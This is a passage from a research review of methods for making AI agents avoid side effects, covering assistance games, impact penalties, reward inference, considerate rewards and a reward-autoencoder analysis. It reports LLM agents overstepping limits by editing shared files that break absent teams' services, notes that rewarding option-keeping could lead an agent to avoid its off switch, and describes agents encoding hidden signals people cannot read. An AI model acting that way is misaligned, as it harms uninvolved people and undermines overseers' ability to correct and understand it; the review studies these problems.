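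Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reports a follow-up study in which 30 human participants used sliders to set rewards for five small maps, none of which contained every type of terrain. They set a proxy reward for each map separately and a joint one for all five together. One robot combined the five separate proxies using the IRD rule, and on 100 new maps it lost less reward than a robot that followed the joint proxy. Participants also found it easier to work on one map at a time. The first robot planned with its mean weights, so its advantage came from better evidence rather than from caution. The study did not measure side effects separately.

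### Waiting for the true reward

An agent that maximizes expected reward can still be cautious if it expects to learn more later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli analyze a delayed specification assistance game, which Turner also uses in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The assistant starts with a probability distribution over reward functions. The human does nothing until a random time step, when she tells the assistant the entire true reward function. Until then, the assistant can't learn more about what she wants. The paper compares this to an empty restaurant, which should prepare for the range of orders its next customer might place.

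Once the assistant knows the reward function, it just follows the best policy for it. The difficult part is deciding what to do before that. By Theorem 2.7, the assistant's expected score is

(1 − γ) · E[Σ_{i=0..t} γ^i · R̄(s_i)] + E[γ^(t+1) · POWER(s_t)]

In this formula, t is the time of the announcement, R̄ is the mean reward function under D, and γ is the discount factor. POWER(s) measures how well the assistant could do from state s onward if it knew the reward function, averaged over the reward functions in D. The first term is the reward the assistant collects before the announcement, and the second is the value of the state it has reached by then. As the expected wait grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the assistant's best strategy is to maximize mean reward.

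Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the announcement has the same probability p at every step. The assistant can then treat its problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ. E[R(s)] is the mean reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the most reward that the assistant could collect from s onward under a given reward function, and E[V*(s)] is its average over D. This makes the game far easier to solve, since efficient methods exist for Markov decision processes but not for POMDPs in general. A designer who expects to correct the assistant after about 20 steps would set p to 1/20.

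Suppose, again with invented numbers, that breaking a vase gives the robot a clearer path and so adds 0.05 to the mean reward of every step. But some reward functions in D give more reward when the vase is intact, so breaking it lowers the expected future value from 5 to 4. The table shows what the robot does.

| Chance of the announcement at each step | Gain per step from breaking the vase | Loss per step from breaking it | What the robot does |
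|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | Keeps the vase |
| p = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | Breaks the vase |

The two sides balance when p is about 0.048, or an average wait of 21 steps. The vase is safe only if the robot expects to hear from the human sooner than that.

This agent needs no worst-case rule or reference point, unlike an IRD agent. Missing features are also less of a problem, because D can cover every possible reward function over states. If the state records whether the vase is whole, some of those reward functions will assign a value to its being whole. The designer must still decide how likely each reward function is, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli acknowledge is hard in practice.

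### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli did not train an agent to solve their game. They used it to grade attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact penalty that Turner and colleagues had also tried in SafeLife. An AUP agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

where R is the task reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The designer generates n auxiliary goals, usually at random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for the i-th goal after taking action a. The agent thus pays for any action that changes its ability to pursue other goals, whether the ability rises or falls.

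The tests used two gridworlds, Options and Damage. Options is Leike and colleagues' level with the box and the corner. In Damage, a person paces back and forth, and the side effect is the agent bumping into them. The researchers scored each agent as though the human had announced her reward function at step 10. The score was the agent's reward from the first ten steps plus the most it could earn after that.

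They scored both agents on 1,000 random reward functions and two handwritten ones, none of which the agents had seen. Their "true" reward gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect, and the inverse reward flips both signs.

| AUP agent compared with an ordinary agent | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards on which AUP scored higher | 780 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 |
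| Mean difference on random rewards | +15.59 | +1.22 |
| Median difference on random rewards | +10.27 | −0.03 |
| Difference on the "true" reward | +472 | +495 |
| Difference on the inverse reward | −2 | −20 |

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli point out that the large gains on the "true" reward are unsurprising because AUP was designed to pass levels like these. The inverse reward is a more interesting test. Although the AUP agent avoided the side effect, it would have lost little if the designer had wanted the opposite.

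The results on random rewards are weaker than the 780 suggests. AUP's auxiliary goals came from the same distribution as the random test rewards, which should have favored it, yet it won only about half the time in Damage, although it avoided the person there. The researchers were unsure why the two levels differed. Perhaps bumping into a person closes off few of the agent's own options, so a score based on random goals would barely reflect the harm.

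Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli show that an agent can solve the game by maximizing its mean reward minus a penalty for having less attainable value than it would under a baseline policy. The penalty is weighted by p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the designer corrects the agent. This would explain the role of the penalty weight λ, since a designer who is more likely to correct the agent should make the penalty larger. But they state that they have not derived any existing method as a solution to the game. They also call choosing a baseline, and deciding how to count gains and losses in ability, "more of an art than a science".

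The game rewards an agent for gaining abilities, whereas AUP penalizes it for doing so. The researchers tried AUP without the absolute value, which penalized gains and rewarded losses. The agent behaved exactly as before in both levels, which suggests that boards this small can't be used to tell which version is right.

Rewarding ability is risky because an agent rewarded for keeping its options open may also stop people from correcting it. The incentive that leads a household robot to save the vase might also lead it to stay away from its off switch. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli mention this danger and add that an agent might wander too far away to be corrected. Neither can happen in their game, where the assistant's actions don't affect the time of the announcement.

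### When the goal keeps moving

Hendrik Mayer's 2024 thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, which Hadfield-Menell supervised, studies small games that a human and a robot play together. Each game has two or four nodes, and the human's goal moves among them. An irreversible action permanently removes a possible move, and Mayer measured impact by counting these actions.

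Mayer studied moving goals partly because a robot that expects preferences to change might be more reluctant to do anything irreversible. The delayed specification game supports this, because its assistant keeps the vase in case the human turns out to want it. But Mayer's robot took more irreversible actions when the goal moved more often, except with an optimal human, when it rarely took any.

This may be because options are valuable only to an agent that will find out which one to use. In the delayed specification game, the human eventually reveals everything, whereas Mayer's robot had to learn from a human who might be acting at random. The robot that gives even odds to +20 and −20 for the vase gets an average reward of 10 if it acts at once. If it can wait for a signal without losing reward, its average rises to 19 when the signal is always right and 14 when the signal is right 75% of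 the time. A signal that is right 55% of the time or less can't improve the robot's decision, so keeping the vase whole while it waits gains it nothing.

When the goal moves frequently, the signal is also less useful, because what the robot has learned is soon out of date. There may be other explanations, such as the robot helping an error-prone human by closing off a route she would otherwise take by mistake.

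Mayer's thesis tests the cooperative proposal more directly than IRD or the delayed specification game in that the robot has to act alongside a human whose goal it serves. But it measures side effects less directly, because an irreversible action may be what the human wants, and a game with four nodes has little room for objects outside the task, such as a vase. The result is still discouraging for CIRL as a remedy, because people at home are at best approximately optimal.

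### A second person in the room

Later experiments that apply a CIRL game to side effects are hard to find. The closest recent one is probably *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which adds a bystander to the usual pair of user and assistant. Yang, Cakmak, Zhang and Kleiman-Weiner placed all three on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted an assistant as harming the bystander if the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened next than with an assistant that acted at random.

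Assistants that inferred the user's goal harmed the bystander in 49% of layouts when they could only push adjacent boxes. The figure rose to 96% when they could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. With these added powers, the assistants learned to freeze her whenever she tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that the assistant treated her movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. They also trained assistants with the same powers to increase the user's influence over future states without inferring any goal. These assistants harmed the bystander in only 27% of layouts.

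This is not a strict CIRL game, because the user was a fixed path-planning program that could not teach the assistant anything. The user's goals also included no concern for the bystander, so the assistant had no such concern to infer. The experiment shows what can happen in the two-player setup when the user is indifferent to everyone else. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time, but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. A penalty for changing the environment would not have freed her either, because the assistant would have incurred no penalty by leaving the box in place.

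## Protecting other people's interests without a cooperative game

Several groups have tried to keep agents from harming other people's interests without treating the human and the agent as partners in a game. Most of their agents learn about people from other sources, such as the condition of a room, a list of what others might want, or a report of damage already done. In one method, the agent learns nothing about people, and a human instead moves objects it might damage, such as a vase.

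### What an intact vase reveals

Someone who lives in a room full of vases has had many chances to break them. If the vases are all intact when a robot arrives, she has probably been taking care. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this observation into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The robot never sees the person, Alice, do anything. It sees a single state of the world, s₀, and works out which reward parameters θ would have led her to leave the world like that:

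p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every possible past τ, a sequence of states and actions, that ends in s₀. The algorithm assumes that Alice usually, though not always, chose the better action for her θ. It finds the θ that makes s₀ most likely and adds this to the reward that the designer wrote:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ · θ_spec

Here λ sets how much the written task counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person who doesn't care about the vase breaks it on 10% of days and a person who does care breaks it on 1%. If the robot starts with a 5% belief that the person values the vase, seeing it intact for 30 days raises that belief to about 48%, without any demonstrations or questions. In the earlier example, the robot takes the detour once its belief passes 10%, which happens here after eight days.

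Shah and colleagues built small gridworlds in which the written reward usually left out something Alice cared about. They compared RLSP with an agent that followed the written reward, one penalized for any departure from the features of s₀, and one that used the reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues.

| Agent | Vase in the room | Toy train | Apples | Batteries, complete reward | Batteries, incomplete reward | Vase far from Alice's route |
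|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty for any departure | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Only with a small penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
| Reachability penalty | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Only with a small penalty | Fails | Succeeds |
| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The levels with batteries test the claim that nobody needs to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. A toy train stops unless someone feeds it a battery, and nobody replaces the batteries. Both penalties penalize the robot for using a battery. Because one battery was gone and the train was still running, RLSP inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot delivered the other battery. RLSP also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fitted both explanations almost equally well.

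RLSP broke the vase in the last column. Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it also considered routes on which she would have had to walk around it. RLSP is also sensitive to how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, it learns little. If the time is too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid but misjudges what she wants done. For example, if it assumes she picked only two apples in 100 steps, it would infer that she hardly wants apples.

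In these tests the robot knew exactly how its world worked and had hand-written features that included the number of broken vases. It would not have protected a vase that its features left out. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and ran its tests in a physics simulator. Its algorithm could work out a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from one or a few snapshots of it. The tests measured how well the algorithm copied skills, not whether it avoided side effects. The paper also notes that a messy room is poor evidence of how clean its owner would like it, since the owner may just be too busy to tidy up.

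### Adding other people's rewards

Another approach is to estimate how a situation will turn out for someone else. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) bases this estimate on the golden rule. The robot imagines trading places with the other party and evaluates the result by its own learned values, and a selfishness weight sets how much its own position counts. In one gridworld, the robot shared a room with a wandering cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. More selfish robots injured the cat more often and survived more easily, because the cat was the only danger and left the room once injured. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without hurting the cat. The method works only when similar things are rewarding to both parties, and Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself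 into a wall while a cat would not.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that others resemble the robot. It quotes the 2016 passage on externalities and treats a side effect as negative if it impedes other agents' future wellbeing or agency. It avoids a cooperative setup because a robot can't make people cooperate consistently and rationally, or at all. Instead, the robot finishes its task, and then other people use the same space, following fixed habits.

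The robot has a set of possible value functions V, each of which gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward, and a probability P(V) for each. On every step before the last, it receives α₁ · r₁, where r₁ is its own task reward. On the step that ends its task, it receives

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′)

where s′ is the state it leaves behind. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much it weighs its own reward and other people's. With α₂ = 0 it ignores everyone else, and with α₁ = 0 it ignores itself. Alamdari and colleagues tried three versions of F:

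- Expected return: Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- Worst case: the lowest V(s′) among the value functions that the robot considers possible
- Losses only: Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), which gives no credit for leaving people better off than they were in the initial state s₀

The choice between expected return and worst case can determine whether the robot breaks the vase. In the earlier example, the robot gains 2 by breaking it and assigns a 5% chance to someone losing 20 as a result, an expected loss of 1. If α₁ and γ are both 1 and an intact vase counts as zero for everyone, the expected-return version spares the vase only when α₂ is above 2. The worst-case version spares it whenever α₂ is above 0.1, however unlikely the loss is.

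In one gridworld, six agents enter by different doors and all want to play with the same doll. A robot that follows only its own reward takes the doll away. The expected-return version makes the robot leave the doll close to most of the agents, and the worst-case version makes it leave the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest possible walk. The losses-only version makes it leave the doll where it found it, since moving it would inconvenience one of the six.

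The main test used a shared kitchen. Alamdari and colleagues compared their robot with one, based on later work by Krakovna and colleagues, that tries to preserve its own ability to do future tasks. The table gives the extra steps for the robot, then for the next person.

| What the robot's reward includes | Salad | Peanuts | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own task | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / cannot finish | 0 / 0 |
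| Its own task and its own future tasks | 1 / 0 | 1 / cannot finish | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| Its own task and the next person's | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

The two more careful robots behave alike when the next person has the same abilities as they do. In the salad task, for example, both close the fridge. They behave differently when the next person's abilities differ from theirs. After cooking with peanuts, the robot that plans for itself wipes the kitchen down, which is not enough for someone with an allergy, while the considerate robot disinfects it. The robot that plans for itself is also tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to get it.

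A high α₂ can make outcomes worse. In a workshop with a single key, a robot that gave no weight to others left without returning the key, so the next agent couldn't work. A small α₂ fixed this with little or no loss of reward. With a much larger α₂, the robot hauled materials for the next agent, which lowered the two agents' average reward. In another test, a robot that gave a garden's owner ten times as much weight as itself gave up 50 points to build a fence around her flowers. The fence also forced a third agent to take a longer route.

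The robot in these tests was certain of what others wanted, or had only a few possibilities to consider. Alamdari and colleagues warn that a wrong P(V) could make the robot actively harmful, and that people's rewards may be on different scales. A robot might also put off finishing its task to avoid the final penalty. They proved that a robot using the expected-return version won't do this if it can finish the task, every step has a negative reward and it doesn't discount future rewards. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restated the method and suggested giving more weight to people with lower expected returns, but reported no new experiments.

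### Changes to what people believe

A robot can harm someone without damaging anything, for example by moving her password book to another drawer so that she no longer knows where it is. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for unintended changes to what others know or believe. An agent may create a false belief, leave someone ignorant, or reveal something true that leads to harm, such as the fact that a mall is open during a pandemic.

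They adapted the considerate reward by replacing V(s′) with V(h, s′), where h is what the human has observed. Two people in the same kitchen can then have different prospects because they have seen different things. In five small experiments, the human couldn't see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. A robot using the adapted reward didn't reduce her reward in any of them. A robot that assumed she could see everything reduced it in three, and a robot that pursued only its own task reduced it in four.

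In one experiment, the robot's shortest route knocked over a "wet floor" sign. The new robot took a penalty of 2 to go around it, which saved the human from a fall with a penalty of 10. In another, the human would have seen food in an open cupboard, not knowing it had expired. The robot closed the door, so she didn't eat the food and get sick.

Closing that cupboard protected her by keeping her uninformed, and the same reward could favor concealment in less innocent cases. The reward depends only on her expected score, so, as Klassen and colleagues acknowledge, it gives the robot no direct reason to avoid causing a false belief that doesn't lower that score. They also wrote the possible human policies by hand.

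### Protecting influence instead of preferences

A robot that doesn't know what people want can still try to preserve their ability to affect what happens. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures this ability as

E(s) = I(A; S′ | s)

which is the mutual information between a person's next few actions A and the resulting state S′. For example, someone who picks at random among four free cells has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence over where she will be one step later. If an assistant freezes her, she has none. To judge whether an assistant disempowers a bystander, the researchers looked three steps ahead and compared her total over an episode with her total under an assistant that acts at random.

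They tested four sets of assistant abilities in 100 random layouts each. An assistant that tried to increase only the user's influence disempowered the bystander in 43% of layouts when it could only push boxes, and in 56% when it could also pull them. The rate fell to 31% when it could move any box from a distance, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. With the same ability, an assistant that inferred the user's goal still did harm in 58% of layouts. In one push-only layout, the influence-seeking assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

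The researchers then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's influence. They compared it with the user-only version on the 106 of 110 new layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward and the bystander significantly more. The sum weighted both people equally, but the researchers point out that nobody knows the right weights.

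This approach doesn't require the assistant to guess what the bystander wants, though the assistant must know what actions she can take. The measure is still a rough proxy for her interests. Alamdari and colleagues object that such a measure may respond to features of the world that people don't want to control.

### Moving the vase instead

The methods so far change what the agent tries to do. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, leave the agent alone and change the room. The robot shows a person sample routes from its current plan. She estimates the damage and picks the rearrangement ω with the highest value of

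U(ω) = (damage before − damage after) − cost of ω

She might roll up a rug or put a vase in a corner. The robot then plans again, and she withdraws any change that leaves it unable to do its task well enough.

The robot doesn't have to represent the rug or the vase, so this method can protect something that no θ describes. It can also deal with side effects that no route avoids, such as when a rug covers the whole floor. However, someone has to notice the problem, and a neighbor's vase is safe only if the person doing the rearranging takes it into account. The method is meant for damage that is unwelcome but not dangerous.

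Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about two cases and analyzed 180 valid responses for each. In the first, a household robot sprays water on the walls, and 74% said they would put up a protective sheet. In the second, a self-driving car speeds through potholes, and 92.5% said they would install a sensor to slow it down. Among those willing, 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. The survey was online and recorded only what people said they would do. About three quarters of respondents in the household case also said they could tolerate the side effect.

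In simulation, a robot pushed a box across a grid containing a rug and a vase, and a simulated person chose among 24 modifications. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, she could find a modification that prevented the damage without changing the robot's plan. Disapproving of individual actions did not help unless the robot generalized from the feedback, because it often replaced a bad action with an equally bad one. Shaping also reduced damage substantially in a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, where giving each car its own feedback would be impractical.

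Saisubramanian and Zilberstein show that the exchange between person and robot is still technically a game. But each player has a separate payoff and doesn't know the other's. The person watches the robot to learn what it will break, which reverses the roles in CIRL, where the robot learns what the person wants by watching her.

### Favors at the expense of absent teams

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) studies the same kind of harm among agents built on large language models. Two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository, and each can edit only its own files. An agent that needs a change to the other's file is supposed to ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stops responding, the file's owner often makes the change as a favor, even though other teams, who are absent, may depend on that file.

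In some tasks, which we call trap tasks, the obvious edit breaks an absent team's service, although a safe edit would also do the job. For example, an agent that needs codes padded to ten characters will break another team's service if it changes the shared padding function for everyone, but not if it adds an optional width that defaults to the old value. Across four models, 43.7% of the favors on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The rate was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three, so much of the harm depended on how carefully a model chose its edit.

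Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm, testing GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks per condition. One group of agents lost points for harm. Others received automatic reports after a failure. A raw report listed the files edited in the last round, and a causal report identified the code that had broken the tests. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Share of favors that did harm | Harmful favors | Safe favors |
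|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The penalty reduced cooperation overall, while agents given either kind of feedback helped more often than before. But the penalty also led to the fewest harmful favors, slightly fewer than causal feedback, because agents under the penalty did fewer favors of any kind. These agents also received repeated feedback about harm, so the comparison does not fully isolate the penalty's effect. Feedback about damage comes too late to save the first vase, so it suits software, where a team can undo a bad edit, better than a living room.

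### Whether the full game is necessary

These studies show that an agent can avoid some side effects without a human partner who knows it is learning and plays her part in the game well. They don't show that a CIRL agent would have done worse, because none of them ran one on the same tasks. The game adds little when the agent already knows what others want. For example, a robot that knows about a person's allergy needs only an incentive to take it into account.

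In the kitchen, however, the researchers supplied that knowledge. A deployed robot would have to get P(V) from somewhere, and Klassen and colleagues suggest a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Bussmann and colleagues likewise propose combining their method with IRL or CIRL where the robot's own preferences are a poor guide to other people's. RLSP learns from people, but it failed to protect the vase that Alice never went near. A single question to Alice could have saved it, and Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask her when its inferred reward conflicts with its instructions. Asking requires some contact with a person, but she and the robot don't have to follow an optimal pair of policies.

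CIRL also leaves a bystander unprotected when the user is indifferent to her. The considerate reward and the joint measure of influence give her an explicit weight, but somebody has to choose that weight, and better inference about what the user wants would not determine it.

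## How a reward autoencoder would work and where it fails

The reward autoencoder relies on the conjecture that an agent whose goal is easy to infer will also do little incidental damage. It therefore does not have to learn or assume what other people's interests are, unlike methods that give an agent a stake in those interests. Amodei and colleagues suggested "standard autoencoding techniques" for training such an agent but did not write down an objective. The objective given here is a reconstruction from standard parts, and the judgments about it rest on reasoning and small calculations, not experiments.

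### Turning behavior into a code

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from that code. The two are trained together to make the copy more accurate. Nothing in this training specifies what the code should mean, so they can end up with any code that lets the decoder rebuild the input accurately.

In the reward autoencoder, the designer draws a reward function R at random from a set of possibilities, such as one reward for carrying a box to the shelf and another for carrying it to the door. The encoder is the agent's policy π(a | s, R), which gives the probability of action a in state s when the reward is R. Following this policy in a room produces some behavior x. The decoder q(R | x) looks at that behavior, or part of it, and gives a probability to each possible reward. The designer looks for the policy and decoder that maximize

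E[task return under R] + β · E[log₂ q(R | x)]

The first term is the average reward from the task. The second is zero if the decoder always gives the correct R a probability of 1, and it falls as that probability falls. A probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit, because log₂ ½ = −1. The weight β therefore sets how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid losing one bit.

Training repeats five steps:

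1. Draw a reward R and a room layout.
2. Run the policy with that R and record the behavior.
3. Show the decoder whatever part of the behavior it may see, and note the probability it gives to R.
4. Adjust the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, using the task reward plus β · log₂ q(R | x).
5. Adjust the decoder so that it gives the true R a higher probability. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the designer knows the right answer.

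The loop adapts a template from *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), in which agents had no task except to make random labels recognizable from their behavior. After training, a person can replace the decoder.

The method needs more than one possible reward, but the goal never changes in the experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed. If there is only one possible R, the decoder can identify it correctly before the agent moves, so the second term is always zero. Anyone who tests the reward autoencoder in that experiment will have to vary the goal as well.

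### What the decoder's score measures

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with umbrellas. Someone who always checks a perfectly reliable forecast reveals by her umbrella whether it will rain. Someone who glances at the clouds reveals a little, and someone who doesn't mind getting wet reveals nothing. For a reward R and behavior x, the mutual information is

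I(R; x) = H(R) − H(R | x)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the reward before anyone sees the agent move. It is one bit for two equally likely rewards and three bits for eight. H(R | x) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward.

Calculating this directly requires p(R | x), the correct probability of each reward given the behavior, which is usually out of reach. The decoder supplies an estimate of it. The decoder's average score has two parts:

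E[log₂ q(R | x)] = −H(R | x) − E[D(p ‖ q)]

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is never negative. Adding H(R) to both sides gives

E[log₂ q(R | x)] + H(R) = I(R; x) − E[D(p ‖ q)] ≤ I(R; x)

The designer chooses how to draw R, so H(R) is a constant. Adding it to the second term of the objective gives a lower bound on the mutual information between reward and behavior. Suppose two equally likely goals always lead to different paths, so the behavior reveals one bit. If the decoder assigns the right goal a probability of only 80%, the second term is log₂ 0.8 ≈ −0.32, and the bound is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. The bound reaches one bit when the decoder assigns the right goal a probability of 100%.

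The mathematics predates 2016. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, trace the bound to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, used it to make an image generator reflect a hidden code, and the bound quickly reached its maximum with ten equally likely codes. *InfoGAN* came out in the same month as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and John Schulman co-wrote both.

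The formula also casts doubt on the conjecture that side effects make a goal harder to decode. Let y be the side effects that accompany a path x. Then I(R; x, y) ≥ I(R; x), because an ideal observer can ignore anything that doesn't help. Seeing broken vases along the path, for example, would not make the goal harder for such an observer to decode. Any pressure against side effects must therefore come from limits on what the decoder sees or how well it interprets it.

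### Two rooms

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the decoder has such a limit because it receives only the first half of the agent's path. The two possible goals are equally likely, and β is 3.

In the first room, both goals share a shortcut that returns 10 and breaks a vase. Each goal also has its own detour, which returns 8 and breaks nothing. Suppose the decoder is fixed in advance, and that it identifies the goal from either detour but gives the two goals even odds after the shortcut. An agent that always takes the shortcut loses one bit, which carries a penalty of 3, and scores 10 − 3 = 7. An agent that takes the detours loses nothing and scores 8. The vase survives, although neither the task reward nor the decoder's score includes a term for it. This is the effect Amodei and colleagues hoped for.

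In the second room, the shared route is a clear aisle that returns 10 and harms nothing. Each goal also has its own path, which returns 8 and knocks over a different vase. The objective again scores the aisle at 7 and the separate paths at 8. The agent now breaks a vase in every episode to show where it is going, whereas an agent trained only on the task would have done no damage. The objective favors routes that differ between goals, whether or not they cause damage.

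Training the decoder along with the agent changes both results. The agent can use the shared route for one goal and a separate route for the other, and the decoder learns which route goes with which goal. No information is lost, and the average return is 9, which is better than 8. In either room, a vase breaks half the time. Raising β doesn't help in the first room, because two detours are no easier to decode than one detour and one shortcut, and their average return is lower.

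The effect would disappear if the agent could signal its goal while losing less reward. Suppose it can pause for one step and lose 0.1 reward. If it pauses only when it has the second goal, it can take the shared route every time and score 9.95. A decoder that sees the whole path, including the agent's final position, doesn't need the pause because every successful route reveals the goal. The agent then takes the route with the highest return.

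| Decoder | First room: shortcut breaks a vase | Second room: shared aisle is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Vase breaks every time | No damage |
| Fixed, sees the first half | No damage | A vase breaks every time |
| Trained, sees the first half | Vase breaks half the time | A vase breaks half the time |
| Trained, sees the first half, agent can pause | Vase breaks every time | No damage |
| Sees the whole path | Vase breaks every time | No damage |

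Training may not reach these solutions. Sokota and colleagues study Markov coding games, in which a sender and a receiver receive the sender's task return plus a bonus if the receiver decodes a message. They point out that a sender may first learn to always take the action with the highest task reward. The receiver then has nothing to learn from, and the sender gains nothing by starting to signal. In the first room, such an agent scores 7 on the shortcut. If it tries a detour that the decoder has never seen, the decoder still gives even odds and the agent scores 8 − 3 = 5. It therefore stays on the shortcut and breaks the vase every time. A larger β lowers both scores equally, so the shortcut still scores higher.

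### Codes that only the decoder can read

The pause in the example is a private code that a decoder can learn to read but that means nothing to a person. Such codes can carry a lot of information. An algorithm by Sokota and colleagues encoded black-and-white images of 22 by 22 pixels in the moves of an agent playing the video game Pong, and the agent lost no points. The receiver had the rule the sender used to choose its moves, and it recovered every pixel.

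They prove that, averaged over messages, the sender takes each action exactly as often as it would with nothing to send, so the probability of each path doesn't change. If an agent signaled its goal this way while taking a shortcut common to all its goals, the decoder could identify the goal perfectly, but the agent would break the vase just as often as before.

A designer might hide the actions and show the decoder only the resulting states. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Wu, Chen and Gündüz, 2025) proved that the agent can still send messages in this case, at a maximum rate equal to the largest possible mutual information between its action and the next state, given the current one. Hiding the actions removes codes that leave no trace in the room, so the agent has to signal through where it goes and what it changes. This is the wrong incentive if the designer wants the environment left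 alone. Achiam and colleagues hid actions from the decoder of VALOR, their method for learning skills, to force the agent to manipulate its environment.

A high score from a trained decoder also doesn't mean that a person could read the goal. In an example from image processing, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a pair of networks to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The training rewarded the second network for recovering the original photograph. That network reproduced black dots on a white roof, even though the map showed the area as plain gray. The first network had encoded the missing detail in variations in the map too faint for people to notice. Small changes to the map, including JPEG compression, ruined the reconstruction.

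Agents find similar loopholes. Achiam and colleagues had the impression that a more powerful decoder more easily picked up on undetectably small differences between paths. In *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) used a related method to train a simulated running robot to behave in a recognizably different way for each of 50 labels. None of the 50 behaviors it learned was useful. The robot held still in different poses, sometimes on its back, and its decoder seemed to tell them apart.

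Adding noise to the decoder's input would wipe out the faintest codes. But the agent could respond with a stronger signal, such as swerving wider or pushing a chair aside, which would change the room more than before.

Removing the decoder doesn't solve this either. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents directly for the information in their behavior, but acknowledge in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* that this information sets only an upper limit on what an observer with limited abilities can work out.

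### A harmful goal can be easy to read

Even a person who reads the agent perfectly learns only the reward function that the designer gave it. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, an observer correctly infers that goal, but she learns nothing about whether the robot will spare the vase, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. It would be even easier to infer the goal of a robot that was rewarded for smashing vases.

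An agent's goal can be readable from the outcomes even if the agent never achieves it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) considers a person who pursues one of several goals through an interface. If someone rewires the interface so that every goal produces the wrong outcome, every attempt fails. But if each outcome still corresponds to exactly one goal, the outcomes reveal the goal as well as before, so the mutual information between goals and outcomes doesn't change.

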